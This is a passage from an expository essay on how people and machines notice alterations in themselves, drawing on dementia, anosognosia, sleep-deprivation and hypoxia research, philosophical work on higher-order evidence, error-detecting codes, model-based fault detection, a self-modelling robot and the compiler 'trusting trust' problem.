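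*The Petrified Self 10 Years After* (Lenzoni, Morris and Mograbi, 2020) returns to the idea. In the most telling result it reviews, patients estimated how well they would do on a memory test. Their estimates became more accurate after they took the test, but an hour later were as inaccurate as they had been at the start. The patients had noticed how badly they did but had not kept the information. In another study, memory training improved both the patients' memories and their judgements of them, but they still overestimated how much they would remember.

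For a short time after the test, these patients may have had everything they needed to notice a change: an old belief about how good their memory was and fresh evidence that it was now worse. The review doesn't report whether any of them drew that conclusion, and any who did had probably forgotten it an hour later. So a patient might discover the same change many times and never be able to tell anyone about it the next day.

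Other evidence fits the hypothesis less well. If patients fail to update their self-descriptions because they forget, those with worse memories should have more outdated self-descriptions. But Rankin and colleagues found that patients with frontotemporal dementia, whose memories usually hold up better at first, were much less accurate about themselves than patients with early Alzheimer's disease. Juskenaite and colleagues conclude that K.R.'s main problem was probably not her memory. They think she may have been able to imagine correctly how she would act but unable to see how other people would judge it. Someone who doesn't realise that her remarks are cold can't learn from them that she has become cold, even if she remembers them well.

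Juskenaite and colleagues also cite a 2014 experiment by Jedidi and colleagues with patients in the first stage of Alzheimer's disease. The patients' ratings of themselves matched neither their relatives' ratings of how they used to be nor those of how they were at the time, which suggests that they were not simply describing their earlier selves. They also reported about as much change in their personalities over the past ten years as healthy people did, so they did not think of themselves as fixed. But they seemed to miss the larger change that the disease had caused.

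Lenzoni and colleagues accept that failing memory is only one cause, and that frontal lobe damage can also prevent patients from monitoring themselves. They stress that the metaphor was not meant to suggest that patients cannot change. It applies to what patients say about themselves when asked, not to the whole self. People with mild dementia can still tell the story of their lives, and one study found them more concerned than healthy people about whether they were still the same.

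### Old and new, held apart

Suppose a friend moves from Leeds to York. If you erase her old address and write in the new one, your address book is correct but doesn't show that she has moved. If you never update it, you will mistake her old address for her current one. To tell from the book alone that she has moved, you need both addresses and some indication of which is newer.

K.C.'s ratings reflected an updated self-description, which can be accurate and still hide the fact that a person has changed. Language models may have the same problem after developers retrain them. K.R.'s ratings reflected an outdated self-description. It preserved the baseline she needed to detect a change, but she used it to answer questions about the present, so she had nothing to compare it with. More accurate self-knowledge would not necessarily have helped either of them notice a change. If someone had replaced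 K.R.'s old self-description with a correct new one overnight, she would have known what she was like but would have had no reason to think she had ever been different.

The two descriptions also have to stay separate. If a very outgoing person becomes very shy and averages the two, she will describe herself as moderately sociable, which she has never been. The patients with Alzheimer's disease may have done something similar when describing their dominance, since on average they placed themselves between their relatives' descriptions of their past and present. An averaged description is a poor guide to both the baseline and the present, and it doesn't show which way the person has changed.

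Even healthy people may not remember their earlier selves accurately. Halilova (2019), in *Temporal Self-Appraisal in Developmental Amnesia*, describes a theory that people judge their past selves in whatever way makes them feel good about themselves now. If this theory is right, someone who thinks she has grown more patient may be misremembering her earlier self, much as Sanborn may have misremembered how the coffee used to taste. A description written at the time would protect her against this mistake.

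A good test of whether patients notice a change would therefore ask them to rate themselves twice, once as they are and once as they used to be, and compare both with ratings that relatives made at the time. K.R.'s reported self-ratings cover only the present. Ratings of her earlier self could have shown whether she had one description for both periods or two. Without them, the claim that she was unaware of her transformation depends mainly on what her family and the researchers observed.

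K.R. was the same living human being before and after she became ill, but this evidently did not enable her to notice that she had changed. Her self-description did not either, but it helped the researchers identify the change. She still described the woman she used to be, and they could compare that description with what her daughter now observed.

K.R.'s daughter could also have told her how she had changed. This would have given K.R. the current description she lacked, and perhaps she could have briefly compared it with her own. But K.R. forgot things she had been thinking of only moments before, so her daughter would have had to keep telling her.

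## When the alteration impairs the judgement that would notice it

Unlike K.R., some patients with a paralysed arm can follow and remember what a doctor tells them about it, but they don't believe it. In 1914, the neurologist Joseph Babinski described stroke patients who seemed not to know that one side of their body was paralysed. He called this anosognosia, a word doctors now also use for unawareness of other deficits, such as those of dementia. Paralysis is a clearer test than personality because an observer can see whether an arm has moved, without relying on a relative's memories.

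*What Is the Sense of Agency and Why Does it Matter?* quotes the case of C.R., a patient who always said that her paralysed left arm worked. When examiners asked her to move it, she tried, and after a few seconds she "appeared to be satisfied with her performance". Some patients also remember things they cannot have done. Besharati, Crucianelli and Fotopoulou (2014), in *Restoring awareness*, give the example of a patient who claims to have just walked to the bathroom and to be too tired to show anyone.

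The condition is common at first and usually passes. In *Anosognosia for hemiplegia*, Vocat, Staub and colleagues followed 58 people whose left arm was weak or paralysed after a stroke in the right half of the brain. Within three days of the stroke, 32% were unaware of the problem, falling to 18% a week later and 5% after six months. Estimates range from 1% to 77% across studies, partly because researchers use different criteria. Some count patients who don't mention the arm until asked, but such a patient may just be more worried about something else. Researchers in a stricter study counted only patients who did not admit the paralysis until an examiner demonstrated it, and found a rate of 10–18%.

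### How a failed movement could go unnoticed

It seems odd that anyone could try to lift an arm, fail, and not notice. Jenkinson and Fotopoulou, in *Motor awareness in anosognosia for hemiplegia*, review an explanation that starts from how the brain normally monitors movement:

1. A person intends to lift her arm, and her brain prepares a command to the muscles.
2. A copy of the command goes to a predictor, which works out what the movement should feel and look like.
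3. Signals arrive from her eyes, skin and muscles about what the arm has actually done.
4. A comparator checks these signals against the prediction. If they differ by enough, it produces an error signal, and she can realise that the movement went wrong.

On this account, the impression of having moved comes mainly from the prediction, and the actual signals matter only when they contradict it strongly. Healthy people also correct small errors in their movements without noticing them. Anosognosia would be an extreme form of this, in which people don't notice even that their arm hasn't moved at all.

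Damage at several points could prevent the brain's comparator, which checks predicted movement against sensory feedback, from detecting that an arm is paralysed. Kenneth Heilman proposed that patients never form the intention to move, so their brains predict no movement and an intact comparator detects no mismatch when the arm stays still. Chris Frith and colleagues proposed instead that patients do intend to move and predict the result, but that the signals showing the arm's stillness never arrive or go unnoticed. Anna Berti and colleagues placed the damage in the comparator itself, so that the prediction and signals are both available but the conflict between them goes undetected.

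Heilman's version has some support. When healthy people move either arm, muscles on both sides of the chest contract. In a 1994 study, a patient with anosognosia contracted neither side when asked to squeeze with his affected hand, as if he had never begun to try. But he could apparently squeeze a little with that hand, so Berti and colleagues doubt that he is a good example of the condition. They tested another patient, whose neck muscles on the paralysed side did become active during attempts to reach. In a later experiment, blindfolded patients tried to draw circles with the paralysed hand while drawing straight lines with the healthy one. The lines came out oval, as they do when people actually draw with both hands.

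Patients also seem to retain the ability to represent a movement they can't make. Jenkinson and colleagues showed people a wooden handle at various angles and asked where their thumb would go if they grasped it. Since one hand mirrors the other, the researchers could check answers about the paralysed hand by watching the healthy one. The eight patients with anosognosia were right about 80% of the time, as were the ten paralysed patients without it. It's also unclear, on Heilman's account, why some patients think their arm has moved if they neither intended nor predicted a movement.

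### The motionless rubber hand

Fotopoulou, Tsakiris and colleagues (2008), in *The role of motor intention in motor awareness*, tested directly whether intention produces the false impression. They placed a realistic rubber hand where patients would take it for their own left hand. In each trial, they asked the patient to move the hand, said that an experimenter would move it, or led the patient to expect no movement. They then asked whether the hand had moved. In the trials most relevant here, it had not.

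Four patients with anosognosia were more likely to say that a motionless hand had moved if they had intended to move it themselves. When they expected someone else to move it, they could see that it hadn't moved. Four paralysed patients without anosognosia did not claim that it had moved in either case.

The comparison is well designed, because patients looked at the same still hand each time and only their intention differed. They could evidently see the hand, so inattention to the left side of space can't explain their answers. They could also notice when an expectation had failed, so they had not lost a general ability to detect contradictions. These results are hard to reconcile with Heilman's account, and with the version of Frith's in which no contrary signals get through. They best fit the view that the patient's own prediction overrides what she sees. But there were only four patients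 in each group, so the comparison can't show that all anosognosia works this way.

The comparator also provides much less than a person needs to recognise an alteration. Its baseline is a prediction for a single movement, and its error signal shows only that this attempt failed. The patient still has to work out that the arm will fail every time and that this began with the stroke. N.S., a 27-year-old man whose anosognosia had lasted more than a year after a head injury, tried hard to lift his paralysed arm and exclaimed, "oh, dear me, it's not moving". He could detect a failed movement, at least with his eyes open, but his awareness improved only temporarily.

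### Ninety seconds of video

In 2009, Fotopoulou and three colleagues reported a patient whose awareness did last. According to Besharati and colleagues, L.M. was a 76-year-old woman who had no strength in her left limbs after a stroke. She said she could walk and clap, and that she had been washing and dressing herself. The researchers filmed her as they questioned her. When they asked her to reach out with her left hand, she used her right and then fell silent. When they asked again, she admitted using her right hand, but she did nothing when they asked whether she could do it with her left.

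They then played her a 90-second clip of the interview. She said straight away that she had not been very realistic, and that seeing the video had changed her mind. A month later she still knew that she was paralysed. Her scores on memory and reasoning tests had not improved, but she reported lower mood, perhaps because she now knew that she couldn't walk.

L.M. may have learned from the clip because she saw herself from outside, as she would see another person. Other patients overrate their own walking but answer more accurately when the examiner asks how well he would walk in their condition. It may also have helped that she was not trying to move while she watched, so her brain was producing no prediction to override what she saw. The second explanation fits the rubber hand experiment well. We can't separate the two explanations using this case, because L.M. recovered completely before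 anyone could test her with, for example, a live picture of herself.

L.M.'s recovery was so sudden that it is unlikely to have been a coincidence, even though Vocat and colleagues found that many patients recover without any video. *Another perspective on anosognosia* describes a later attempt with two more patients, and *Metacognition and Perspective-Taking in Alzheimer's Disease* reports that both regained awareness, one 89 days after the stroke, when spontaneous recovery is presumably less frequent. None of these patients watched a different film first for comparison. In a study of 40 people with schizophrenia, those who saw a film of themselves while psychotic gained about as much insight into their illness as those who saw an actor with the same symptoms. Something other than recognising oneself on the screen may therefore explain part of the improvement.

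### Why doesn't the patient work it out?

The comparator account explains how a woman might miss one failed movement, but not why she remains unaware of her paralysis despite the wheelchair, her falls when she tries to get out of bed, and doctors telling her she has had a stroke. Jenkinson and Fotopoulou concede that something else must be wrong with patients who remain unaware despite all this evidence.

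A rival account makes the failure of judgement central. In *Anosognosia and the two-factor theory of delusions*, Davies, Aimola Davies and Coltheart explain anosognosia with a general theory of why people hold beliefs that plainly conflict with the evidence. The theory requires two faults. The first alters the patient's experience, so that her arm seems to work. The second impairs her ability to evaluate beliefs, so that she keeps believing her arm works when she ought to reject the belief. A broken comparator could be the first fault, but on its own it would leave her able to reason that the doctors are probably right.

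An older, related theory by David Levine holds that people don't automatically feel that a limb is paralysed and have to discover it. A patient who can't feel where her arm is, pays no attention to her left side and is confused about her situation will have trouble discovering the paralysis. Vocat and colleagues found that all three problems were associated with anosognosia, and that patients who had lost the sense of their limbs' position and also ignored their left side were unaware of their paralysis more often than patients with only one of these problems. But some patients had these problems and still knew they were paralysed, so the combination is not sufficient to cause anosognosia.

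Evidence about judgement is mixed. Patients with anosognosia did no worse than others on standard tests of mental flexibility, which counts against a general inability to change their minds. But in an earlier study by Anthony Marcel and colleagues, patients often overestimated how well they would do on a task. After trying it, those with left-brain damage usually corrected their estimates, while those with right-brain damage corrected theirs too little. The failure seems narrower, in that patients can reason normally about most things but don't learn enough from their own attempts.

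A third possibility is that patients don't want to know they are paralysed. After recovering, L.M. said that she had kept hoping she could move, and her lower mood suggests that this hope had protected her from distress. But wishful thinking can't be the full explanation, because people paralysed by damage outside the brain have just as much reason to deny it and almost never do. Cold water in the ear can also restore a patient's awareness for a short time, and nobody supposes that it does so by making her more willing to face the paralysis.

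Part of the disagreement may come from treating several conditions as one. Some patients admit that they are paralysed and then try to walk, while others deny it and stay in bed. Some know that their leg is paralysed but not that their arm is. A separate comparator for each function can explain this last group, but a general loss of judgement should affect awareness of both limbs.

### Two weeks of short nights

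A stroke changes a person within minutes, so in principle she can compare her current state with a recent, sharply different one. But lack of sleep can impair someone a little more each day, so that no morning is much worse than the one before.

In *The cumulative cost of additional wakefulness*, Van Dongen, Maislin and colleagues (2003) had 48 healthy adults live in a laboratory. They randomly assigned some to four, six or eight hours in bed each night for 14 nights. Another group went three nights without sleep. The researchers repeatedly measured how often participants failed to respond promptly to a signal, their working memory, and their speed at simple mental tasks. They also asked participants how sleepy they felt.

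People allowed four or six hours of sleep a night performed steadily worse. By the end, they did as badly as people who had missed one or two whole nights of sleep. They felt sleepier over the first few days, but after that their sleepiness ratings hardly changed. The four-hour group performed worse than the six-hour group, yet the two groups' ratings were not clearly different. Van Dongen and colleagues concluded that people were largely unaware of how impaired they had become.

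soon.works' *What Do Two Weeks of Six-Hour Nights Do to Performance?* sets out the figures for one of the sleepiness scales. Ratings rose by more than two points over three days without sleep but by only about one point over 14 short nights. It also gives an estimate of how each curve bends, where 1 would be a straight line. For total sleep loss, the figure was 0.86, and for short nights it was 0.24. If this number is the power to which the number of days is raised, people felt less than twice as much extra sleepiness after 14 short nights as after one. Part of the contrast between the two curves could be due to their length, since three days leave little time for a feeling to level off.

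*Differential Kinetics in Alteration and Recovery of Cognitive Processes* also reports a levelling off, in young men on a week of restricted sleep. Their average sleepiness, measured on a different scale, rose from 3.22 to 4.66 by the fourth day and was 4.73 by the seventh.

One explanation is that the baseline moves. Suppose a woman's performance falls by one point a day, and every morning she compares it with what she has come to regard as normal. Suppose too that after each comparison, her idea of normal moves a quarter of the way towards her present state. The numbers are invented, but they show how a steady decline can feel like a small, stable one:

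| Day | Actual decline | Decline she notices |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| 7 | 7.0 | 3.5 |
| 14 | 14.0 | 3.9 |

However long this goes on, she will never notice a decline of more than four points, because by then her idea of normal is falling as fast as her scores. Her comparison works correctly every morning, but her baseline has moved with the change, as Chase's standard did when he got used to his rewired taste buds. Someone who still compared her with the first day's scores would see the full 14-point decline. K.R. had the opposite problem, because her baseline never moved.

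The sleep data fit this explanation but don't prove it. Felt sleepiness may depend on a brain process that reaches its limit early, while attention depends on one that keeps deteriorating. If so, a person's baseline need not have moved. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers could ask people to rate how sleepy they had been on the first day as well as how sleepy they were now. If the baseline had moved, people should remember the first day's sleepiness as worse than they rated it at the time, or remember their rested state as less alert. The volunteers also rated their sleepiness, not how many mistakes they expected to make, and a tired person may know she is making mistakes without feeling any sleepier than last week.

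### Learning one's own warning signs

Hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen, is more dangerous still, because it can leave a pilot cheerful and confident while it ruins her judgement. Air forces therefore train pilots to recognise it. Instructors take trainees into a sealed chamber and lower the pressure until the air is as thin as at high altitude. The trainees take off their masks and do sums or simple puzzles while the instructors watch. Before putting the masks back on, the trainees try to notice their first signs of hypoxia, such as tingling fingers, hot flushes, light-headedness or trouble concentrating. The first signs differ from person to person, so each trainee is supposed to learn her own.

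She already knows how she normally feels. The training gives her a second baseline by teaching her how she feels when she is short of oxygen, so that she can later recognise the state and attribute it to its cause. Wittgenstein's diarist learned in much the same way to tell from a sensation that his blood pressure was rising.

But if her first sign is tingling fingers at 25 and blurred vision at 35, she may spend the crucial minute waiting for the wrong sign. Asking her at a refresher course whether her signs have changed is a weak check, because the session she has just had may alter her memory of the earlier one. It would be better to compare the lists she wrote during the two sessions, ideally without her having seen the first list between them.

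Even signs that recur reliably may not help her in the air. In the chamber, she knows her oxygen is about to run short and has little to do but watch for the signs, whereas in the cockpit she may be tired and busy, and light-headedness has many harmless causes. A fair test would cut her oxygen without warning on some simulated flights but not others, so that the instructors could measure her false positive rate as well as her detection rate. It would also have to check that she acts on the signs, because by the time they are strong enough to notice, she may no longer be able to work out what they mean.

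### Doubting a sum that is correct

Suppose the pilot feels no signs of impairment but has another reason to suspect it. The philosopher Adam Elga has discussed such a case. A pilot works out that she has enough fuel to reach a more distant airport, then learns that she may well be hypoxic. She knows that hypoxic pilots make mistakes in such calculations while feeling perfectly clear-headed. In David Christensen's example, a hospital doctor decides on a treatment, and then a nurse tells him that he has been awake for 36 hours.

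Most people think that the pilot should now be less sure about the fuel. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Her confidence rests on a calculation that she may have done while impaired.
2. Impaired pilots often get such calculations wrong and feel as sure as she does.
3. Apart from the calculation itself, she has no reason to think that she is an exception.
4. So she should be no more confident in the answer than the reliability of pilots in her position justifies.

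Suppose a pilot thinks there is a 60% chance that she is hypoxic, and that pilots get fuel calculations right 50% of the time when hypoxic and 99% of the time otherwise. Her confidence in her own calculation should then be 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.99, or about 70%. If a wrong answer could mean running out of fuel over the sea, that is a good reason to land sooner.

The argument depends mostly on the third step. Christensen holds that the pilot has to set aside her reasoning about the fuel when she judges how far to trust it. She can't defend that reasoning by saying that her sum is correct and so her mind is evidently working, because an impaired pilot would say this just as readily about a wrong sum.

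If she did the sum correctly, the fuel gauge and the distance still show that she can reach the airport, and learning about her oxygen supply doesn't change how far the plane can fly. In another of Christensen's cases, someone solves a logic puzzle and then learns that he has taken a drug that impairs people's reasoning without their noticing. If his answer follows logically from the puzzle, he could hardly have had better evidence for it, but it seems he should doubt it anyway. Christensen accepts that something is lost when a person takes such a warning seriously, because he may have to give up a belief that his other evidence supports.

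Maria Lasonen-Aarnio objects that this is too much to give up. A pilot who reasoned flawlessly still has evidence that supports her conclusion, and she may even still know that she has enough fuel. On this view, it would be unreasonable for her to ignore the warning, because someone in the habit of ignoring such warnings will usually go wrong, but this criticism of the habit doesn't show that her belief has lost its support.

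She also argues that rules for lowering one's confidence have a problem. The pilot has to apply the rule with the same mind that did the sum, and she might learn that hypoxic pilots misapply the rule too. A second rule could tell her how to respond to that, but she might also misapply the second rule. If the series of rules stops somewhere, the pilot should follow the last rule correctly even when she has evidence that she has got it wrong. It's then hard to explain why she shouldn't also have kept to her original, correct calculation despite the evidence that it was wrong.

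The regress seems a real difficulty for a complete theory of rational belief, but it matters less to the pilot. Even if Lasonen-Aarnio is right that a pilot who reasoned flawlessly still has knowledge, no pilot can tell whether she reasoned flawlessly by rechecking her sum in the same state. She can put on her oxygen mask without settling the matter, since that takes almost no effort and she can redo the sum afterwards.

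A person might also come to suspect an alteration without sensing anything unusual. From the cabin pressure reading and what she knows about other pilots, the pilot can infer that she has probably been altered, though neither identifies a particular change. Van Dongen's volunteers could have reasoned the same way from how many hours they had slept.

### Taking someone else's word

Other people usually notice such alterations sooner than the person affected, so the obvious solution is to believe them. A paralysed patient who is sure that her arm works could, in principle, treat her certainty as one piece of evidence and weigh it against what her doctor says.

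The weight of a patient's certainty that her arm works is quite easy to estimate. In Vocat and colleagues' study, 32% of the patients were unaware of their weak or paralysed arm in the first three days after a stroke. Suppose that practically everyone whose arm does work after a stroke also believes that it works. Her certainty is then about three times as likely if the arm works as if it doesn't. Suppose also that a doctor who examines an arm gets it wrong once in a hundred cases. His verdict of paralysis is then 99 times as likely if she is paralysed as if she isn't. If she considered both possibilities equally likely at the start, she should now put the odds that the doctor is right at about 32 to 1.

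One patient, E.D., seems to have reasoned this way without the arithmetic. Besharati and colleagues quote her as saying of her stroke, "I am not so sure, but the doctors are the experts", and she concluded that she must have had one. She didn't feel that anything had happened to her, but she accepted that it had because she could still judge who was likely to know. The researchers report that she later took the knowledge in as her own.

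E.D. could do this because her impairment was partial. To learn from testimony, a patient has to understand it, judge the person who gives it, let it outweigh her own impression, and remember the result. Anosognosia for paralysis may leave a patient able to do all of these except let testimony outweigh her own impression. Severe Alzheimer's disease had left K.R. unable to remember the result. The two-factor theory predicts that testimony will often fail, because the fault that stops a patient from rejecting her belief when her arm doesn't move may also stop her from rejecting it when a doctor contradicts her. Days or weeks of ordinary conversation in hospital had apparently not persuaded L.M., but a film of herself did, so the form of the evidence can matter as much as its quality.

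A patient can also agree that she is paralysed without understanding it. Some researchers suspect that certain patients who appear to recover have only learned which answer the doctors want, after hearing the same questions many times. To find out whether a patient has learned more than that, the doctors would have to watch what she does. If she says "my left arm is paralysed" and then tries to lift a tray with both hands, she may have learned only to say the sentence.

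The pilot may have no time to assess anyone's testimony. If an air traffic controller hears her slurring her words and tells her to put on her mask, she might feel confident that she is fine and decide he is fussing. She is safer if she decided on the ground, while she had plenty of oxygen and her judgement was unimpaired, to obey such an instruction without judging whether it was justified. She may put on the mask while still convinced that nothing is wrong, and only realise what had happened once she is breathing oxygen again.

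## Machines that detect their own faults

A pilot who decides on the ground to obey any order to put on her mask has chosen her response before her judgement can fail. Engineers similarly decide in advance what will count as a fault in a machine and what the machine should do about it. Some of these arrangements are extremely simple, which shows how little a system needs to detect that something in it has gone wrong.

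### One extra bit

*Error Detecting and Error Correcting Codes* (Hamming, 1950) describes two computers that Bell Telephone Laboratories had built from 8,900 relays, which are electrically operated switches. Two or three relays failed each day. One undetected failure in a computer can spoil every later step of the calculation, whereas a failed relay in a telephone exchange may misdirect one call without affecting the others. The machines therefore checked themselves and stopped a calculation when they detected an error. This often happened at night or at the weekend, when nobody was there to repair them.

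The simplest check that Hamming explains is a parity bit. Suppose a machine stores the seven-bit message 1011001. The message contains four 1s, an even number, so the machine adds a 0. If the number were odd, it would add a 1. Either way, the eight bits contain an even number of 1s, and the machine can count them again later.

| What happens | Eight bits | Number of 1s | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
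| Nothing | 10110010 | 4 | Passes |
| The third bit flips | 10010010 | 3 | Fails |
| The third and fifth bits flip | 10011010 | 4 | Passes |
| Only the parity bit flips | 10110011 | 5 | Fails |

The check catches any single flipped bit but misses any two, because the second flip makes the number of 1s even again. A failed check doesn't necessarily mean the message itself is wrong, since the parity bit may be the only one damaged. Undetected errors are more likely in longer messages. If each bit has a one in a thousand chance of flipping, a thousand-bit message has an 18% chance of exactly two flips, which the check would miss.

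Hamming measured the distance between two sequences by counting the positions in which they differ. Any two different sequences with an even number of 1s differ in at least two positions, so a single flip always produces a sequence that breaks the rule. In general, if all permitted sequences differ from each other in at least *d* positions, a check can detect up to *d* − 1 flips, because it takes at least *d* to turn one permitted sequence into another. For example, if every bit is written three times, only 000 and 111 are permitted. Two flips can turn 000 into 110, which the check detects, but three flips turn it into 111, which the check accepts.

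A machine that also tries to repair the error takes a bigger risk. One of Hamming's codes adds three parity bits to every four bits of message, and the pattern of failed checks gives the position of a single flipped bit. In this code, the number 12 is 0111100. If the fifth bit flips, the checks indicate position 5, and the machine can flip it back. But if the fifth and sixth bits both flip, the checks indicate position 3. The machine then flips the third bit and gets 0101010, which is the code for the number 2. The checks correctly detected an error but gave the wrong position, and after the repair they all pass, so the machine has no remaining sign that anything is wrong.

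All these checks depend on redundancy, meaning the machine stores more bits than the message needs. Eight bits can form 256 sequences, and half of them satisfy the parity rule. If all 256 were valid messages, flipping a bit would produce another valid message, and the error could not be detected from the bits alone.

The checks don't depend on a persisting identity. One machine can write the bits on a tape, and a different machine, built years later, can check them. The second machine doesn't need a copy of the original message or any description of itself, because it checks the tape against a rule that all correct messages obey. But a failed check doesn't prove that the tape has changed, since the first machine may have miscounted and written the wrong parity bit.

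### Subtracting a prediction

Most machines don't produce a sequence of bits. The traditional way to monitor them is to set limits, so that an alarm sounds if, say, an engine gets too hot. *Model-Based Fault Detection and Diagnosis* (Isermann, 2004) calls this method simple and reliable but points out that it reacts only after a fairly large change.

Model-based fault detection is more sensitive. Engineers write equations for how a healthy machine responds to its inputs, run them alongside the real machine, and subtract the predicted output from the measured one. Sheikhi, Gleizer and colleagues (2026), in *Fault Diagnosis in Dynamical Systems*, call the difference a residual. If the residual exceeds a threshold, the system raises an alarm. The comparator account of anosognosia assumes that the brain monitors movement in much the same way.

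Suppose a healthy fan motor turns at 100 revolutions per minute (rpm) for every volt, and the alarm sounds when the residual exceeds 50 rpm in either direction:

| Situation | Voltage | Predicted speed | Measured speed | Residual | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 12 | 1,200 | 1,185 | −15 | No |
| Someone turns the voltage down | 9 | 900 | 890 | −10 | No |
| Worn bearing | 12 | 1,200 | 1,130 | −70 | Yes |

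The prediction already accounts for the voltage, so what remains after the subtraction reflects how the motor works, not its input. This is how a machine can distinguish an alteration to itself from a change in its input. An alarm that sounded whenever the speed fell below 1,000 rpm would get both of the last two rows wrong, because it would sound when someone turned the voltage down and fail to sound for the worn bearing.

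With perfect equations and measurements, any residual would indicate a fault. Sheikhi and colleagues explain that real machines produce residuals even when healthy, because of noise and approximate equations. Engineers must therefore choose between false alarms and missed faults. A threshold of 10 rpm would catch the worn bearing much earlier, but the healthy motor in the first row would also set off the alarm.

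One residual doesn't show what is wrong, since the motor may be slow or the speed sensor may be reading low. Isermann gives the example of a valve that regulates cabin pressure in an airliner. It has two electric motors, one of them in reserve, so its controller has to detect when to switch. The controller calculates several residuals, each of which leaves out one measurement. If the voltage sensor goes wrong, the residuals that use its reading change, while the others stay near zero. The controller also keeps estimating the motor's friction and electrical resistance. Together, these signs could distinguish ten faults, though some only narrowly. For example, a rise in resistance and an error in the voltage reading differed in only one sign.

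### A model that gets used to the fault

Healthy machines change too, as parts settle in and conditions vary. A fixed model may then give more and more false alarms, so engineers often let the model keep learning from recent readings. But a model that keeps learning can also learn to treat a fault as normal.

Suppose the worn bearing slows the fan by 2 rpm a day. With a fixed model and no other source of error, the residual reaches 52 rpm on day 26, and the alarm sounds. Now suppose that after each day's comparison, the model moves its prediction a tenth of the way towards the measured speed. The residual never exceeds 20 rpm, just as the woman on short nights never noticed a decline of more than four points. After 60 days, the motor has slowed by 120 rpm, the model's prediction has fallen by about 100 rpm, and the alarm has not sounded. The adaptive model describes the motor far more accurately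 than the fixed one does, but it is a poor baseline for detecting wear because its predictions follow the motor's decline.

*Fault detection in propulsion motors in the presence of concept drift* (2024) proposes a partial remedy. Its method corrects the model using only readings that have reached a certain age, so that the corrections don't hide real faults. If the fan's model ignored the latest 30 days of readings, it would not yet have adjusted to the fault by day 26, and the alarm would sound as it does with the fixed model. But a motor that lost only 0.5 rpm each day would still go undetected, because its residual would level off at about 20 rpm, 15 from the delay and 5 from the gradual correction. Engineers can lengthen the delay to catch slower faults, but harmless drift will then cause more false alarms. Whatever the delay, some faults will be too slow to detect unless engineers also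 keep a fixed baseline.

### A robot that modelled its own body

In 2006, Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson reported on a four-legged robot that learned its own baseline. It had eight motorised joints and sensors that measured its tilt, but no description of how its parts fitted together. The robot made a random movement, recorded how its body tilted, and generated 15 possible models of its body that might explain the reading. It then searched for the movement on which these models disagreed most, because the result would be the most informative, and made that movement next. After 16 rounds, it used the best model to work out a way of walking.

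The researchers then removed part of a leg. The program repeated the process from its best model so far, arrived at a model with a shorter leg, and worked out a new gait. Bongard told Scientific American that the main advance lay both in the robot's diagnosis and recovery and in its method, "which is to build a model of itself". Earlier robots would have needed a huge number of trial movements. That would be too risky for a damaged planetary rover, which might damage itself further or fall off a cliff.

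I suspect that a robot like this only fits a new model and does not recognise that it has been damaged. A robot built with a short leg could have ended up with the same model and the same gait, and neither robot would need to compare that model with an earlier one in order to walk. Similarly, K.C.'s ratings reflected his new personality but were no evidence that he knew it was new.

A mismatch between expected and actual readings could start a new round of modelling, but so could a signal from outside. After the damage, the program could change only the sizes of the limbs in its model, so the researchers had effectively specified the kind of injury in advance. If the floor had sloped instead, the program would presumably still have inferred a short leg.

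To recognise damage, the robot would have to keep its old model and compare it with the new one. It would also have to check that the old model was once right, which it could do with a record of earlier movements. If the short-leg model predicts today's tilt readings but not last week's, and the old model does the reverse, the leg has probably changed. If the short-leg model predicts last week's readings just as well, the leg was always short and the robot has only corrected its model.

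Some industrial monitors have to distinguish faults from changes that call for a new model. *Continual learning-based probabilistic slow feature analysis for multimode dynamic process monitoring* (2022) describes one for processes with several normal operating modes. When the readings no longer fit its model, the monitor either updates the model to include a new normal mode or raises the alarm. It decides partly by how the process varies from moment to moment, treating unusual variation as a sign of a fault. The monitor might therefore learn a fault as a new normal mode if the fault shifted the readings without changing this pattern of variation.

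*Learning, fast and slow* (2025) describes a system that adds a model only when prediction errors exceed a limit set by a statistical reference. The system keeps using its earlier models alongside the new one, so it at least preserves some evidence of how things used to work.

### When the fault reaches the check

So far, the fault has not affected the part of the machine that does the checking. *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) describes a case where it does. A compiler is a program that translates source code, which people can read, into an executable, which a computer can run. Programmers often use an existing version of a compiler to compile the next one. Thompson showed that an altered compiler could pass its alteration on to later versions even if their source code contained no trace of it. A programmer who read the source code would find nothing wrong, and recompiling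 everything would not help, because she would be using the altered compiler to do it.

Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, explains why a common compiler test can miss an alteration. Developers have a compiler translate its own source code, use the result to translate the same source code again, and check that successive results match. The test finds many accidental errors, but a compiler that reproduces its own alteration will pass because the test compares it only with compilers built from it. Similarly, checking a memory against another memory that shares the same error won't reveal the error.

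Wheeler's solution is to bring in a compiler that someone else produced independently. The obvious comparison would be between the two compilers' translations of the same source code, but these will differ even if both compilers are sound. What should agree is how the translations behave. Two compilers will turn a program that adds 2 and 2 into different executables, for instance, but both executables will print 4. And since a compiler's output is itself an executable, compiling twice gives Wheeler something he can compare exactly. In the simplest case, where the suspect compiler supposedly came from compiling its own source code with itself, the method works as follows:

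1. The independent compiler translates the suspect compiler's source code. This produces a new compiler, which should behave as the source code specifies.
2. The new compiler translates the same source code again.
3. A trusted program compares the result with the suspect compiler, bit by bit.

If the suspect compiler does what its source code says, the two should be identical. Wheeler proved this formally under stated assumptions, one of which is that the compiler always produces the same output from the same input. He also demonstrated the method on four compilers, including a large one widely used in industry and a small one that had been deliberately corrupted.

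A match doesn't show that the source code is harmless, so someone still has to read it. Even a compiler nobody has tampered with could fail the comparison if there aren't enough records of how it was built to build an identical copy. Wheeler found that many organisations had not kept such records for their programs.

The independent compiler can be slow or even contain malicious code, as long as nothing in it affects this comparison. But it is hard to be sure that two programs are independent. Wheeler discusses an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson had different people write programs to the same specification. When one program failed on an input, another was more likely than chance to fail on it too. Wheeler answers that two compilers are extremely unlikely to acquire the same self-reproducing alteration by accident. This seems right, but both compilers could still share ordinary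 mistakes, and he accepts that his method can miss those.

### Whose recognition is it?

Someone might object that none of these machines recognises anything, because their designers supplied both the baseline and its meaning. A parity circuit responds to an odd number of 1s, which indicates an error only because the engineers chose to make the number even. If they had chosen to make it odd, the same response would indicate that all was well. On this view, the engineers recognise the error, and the circuit is just an instrument they use, like a thermometer.

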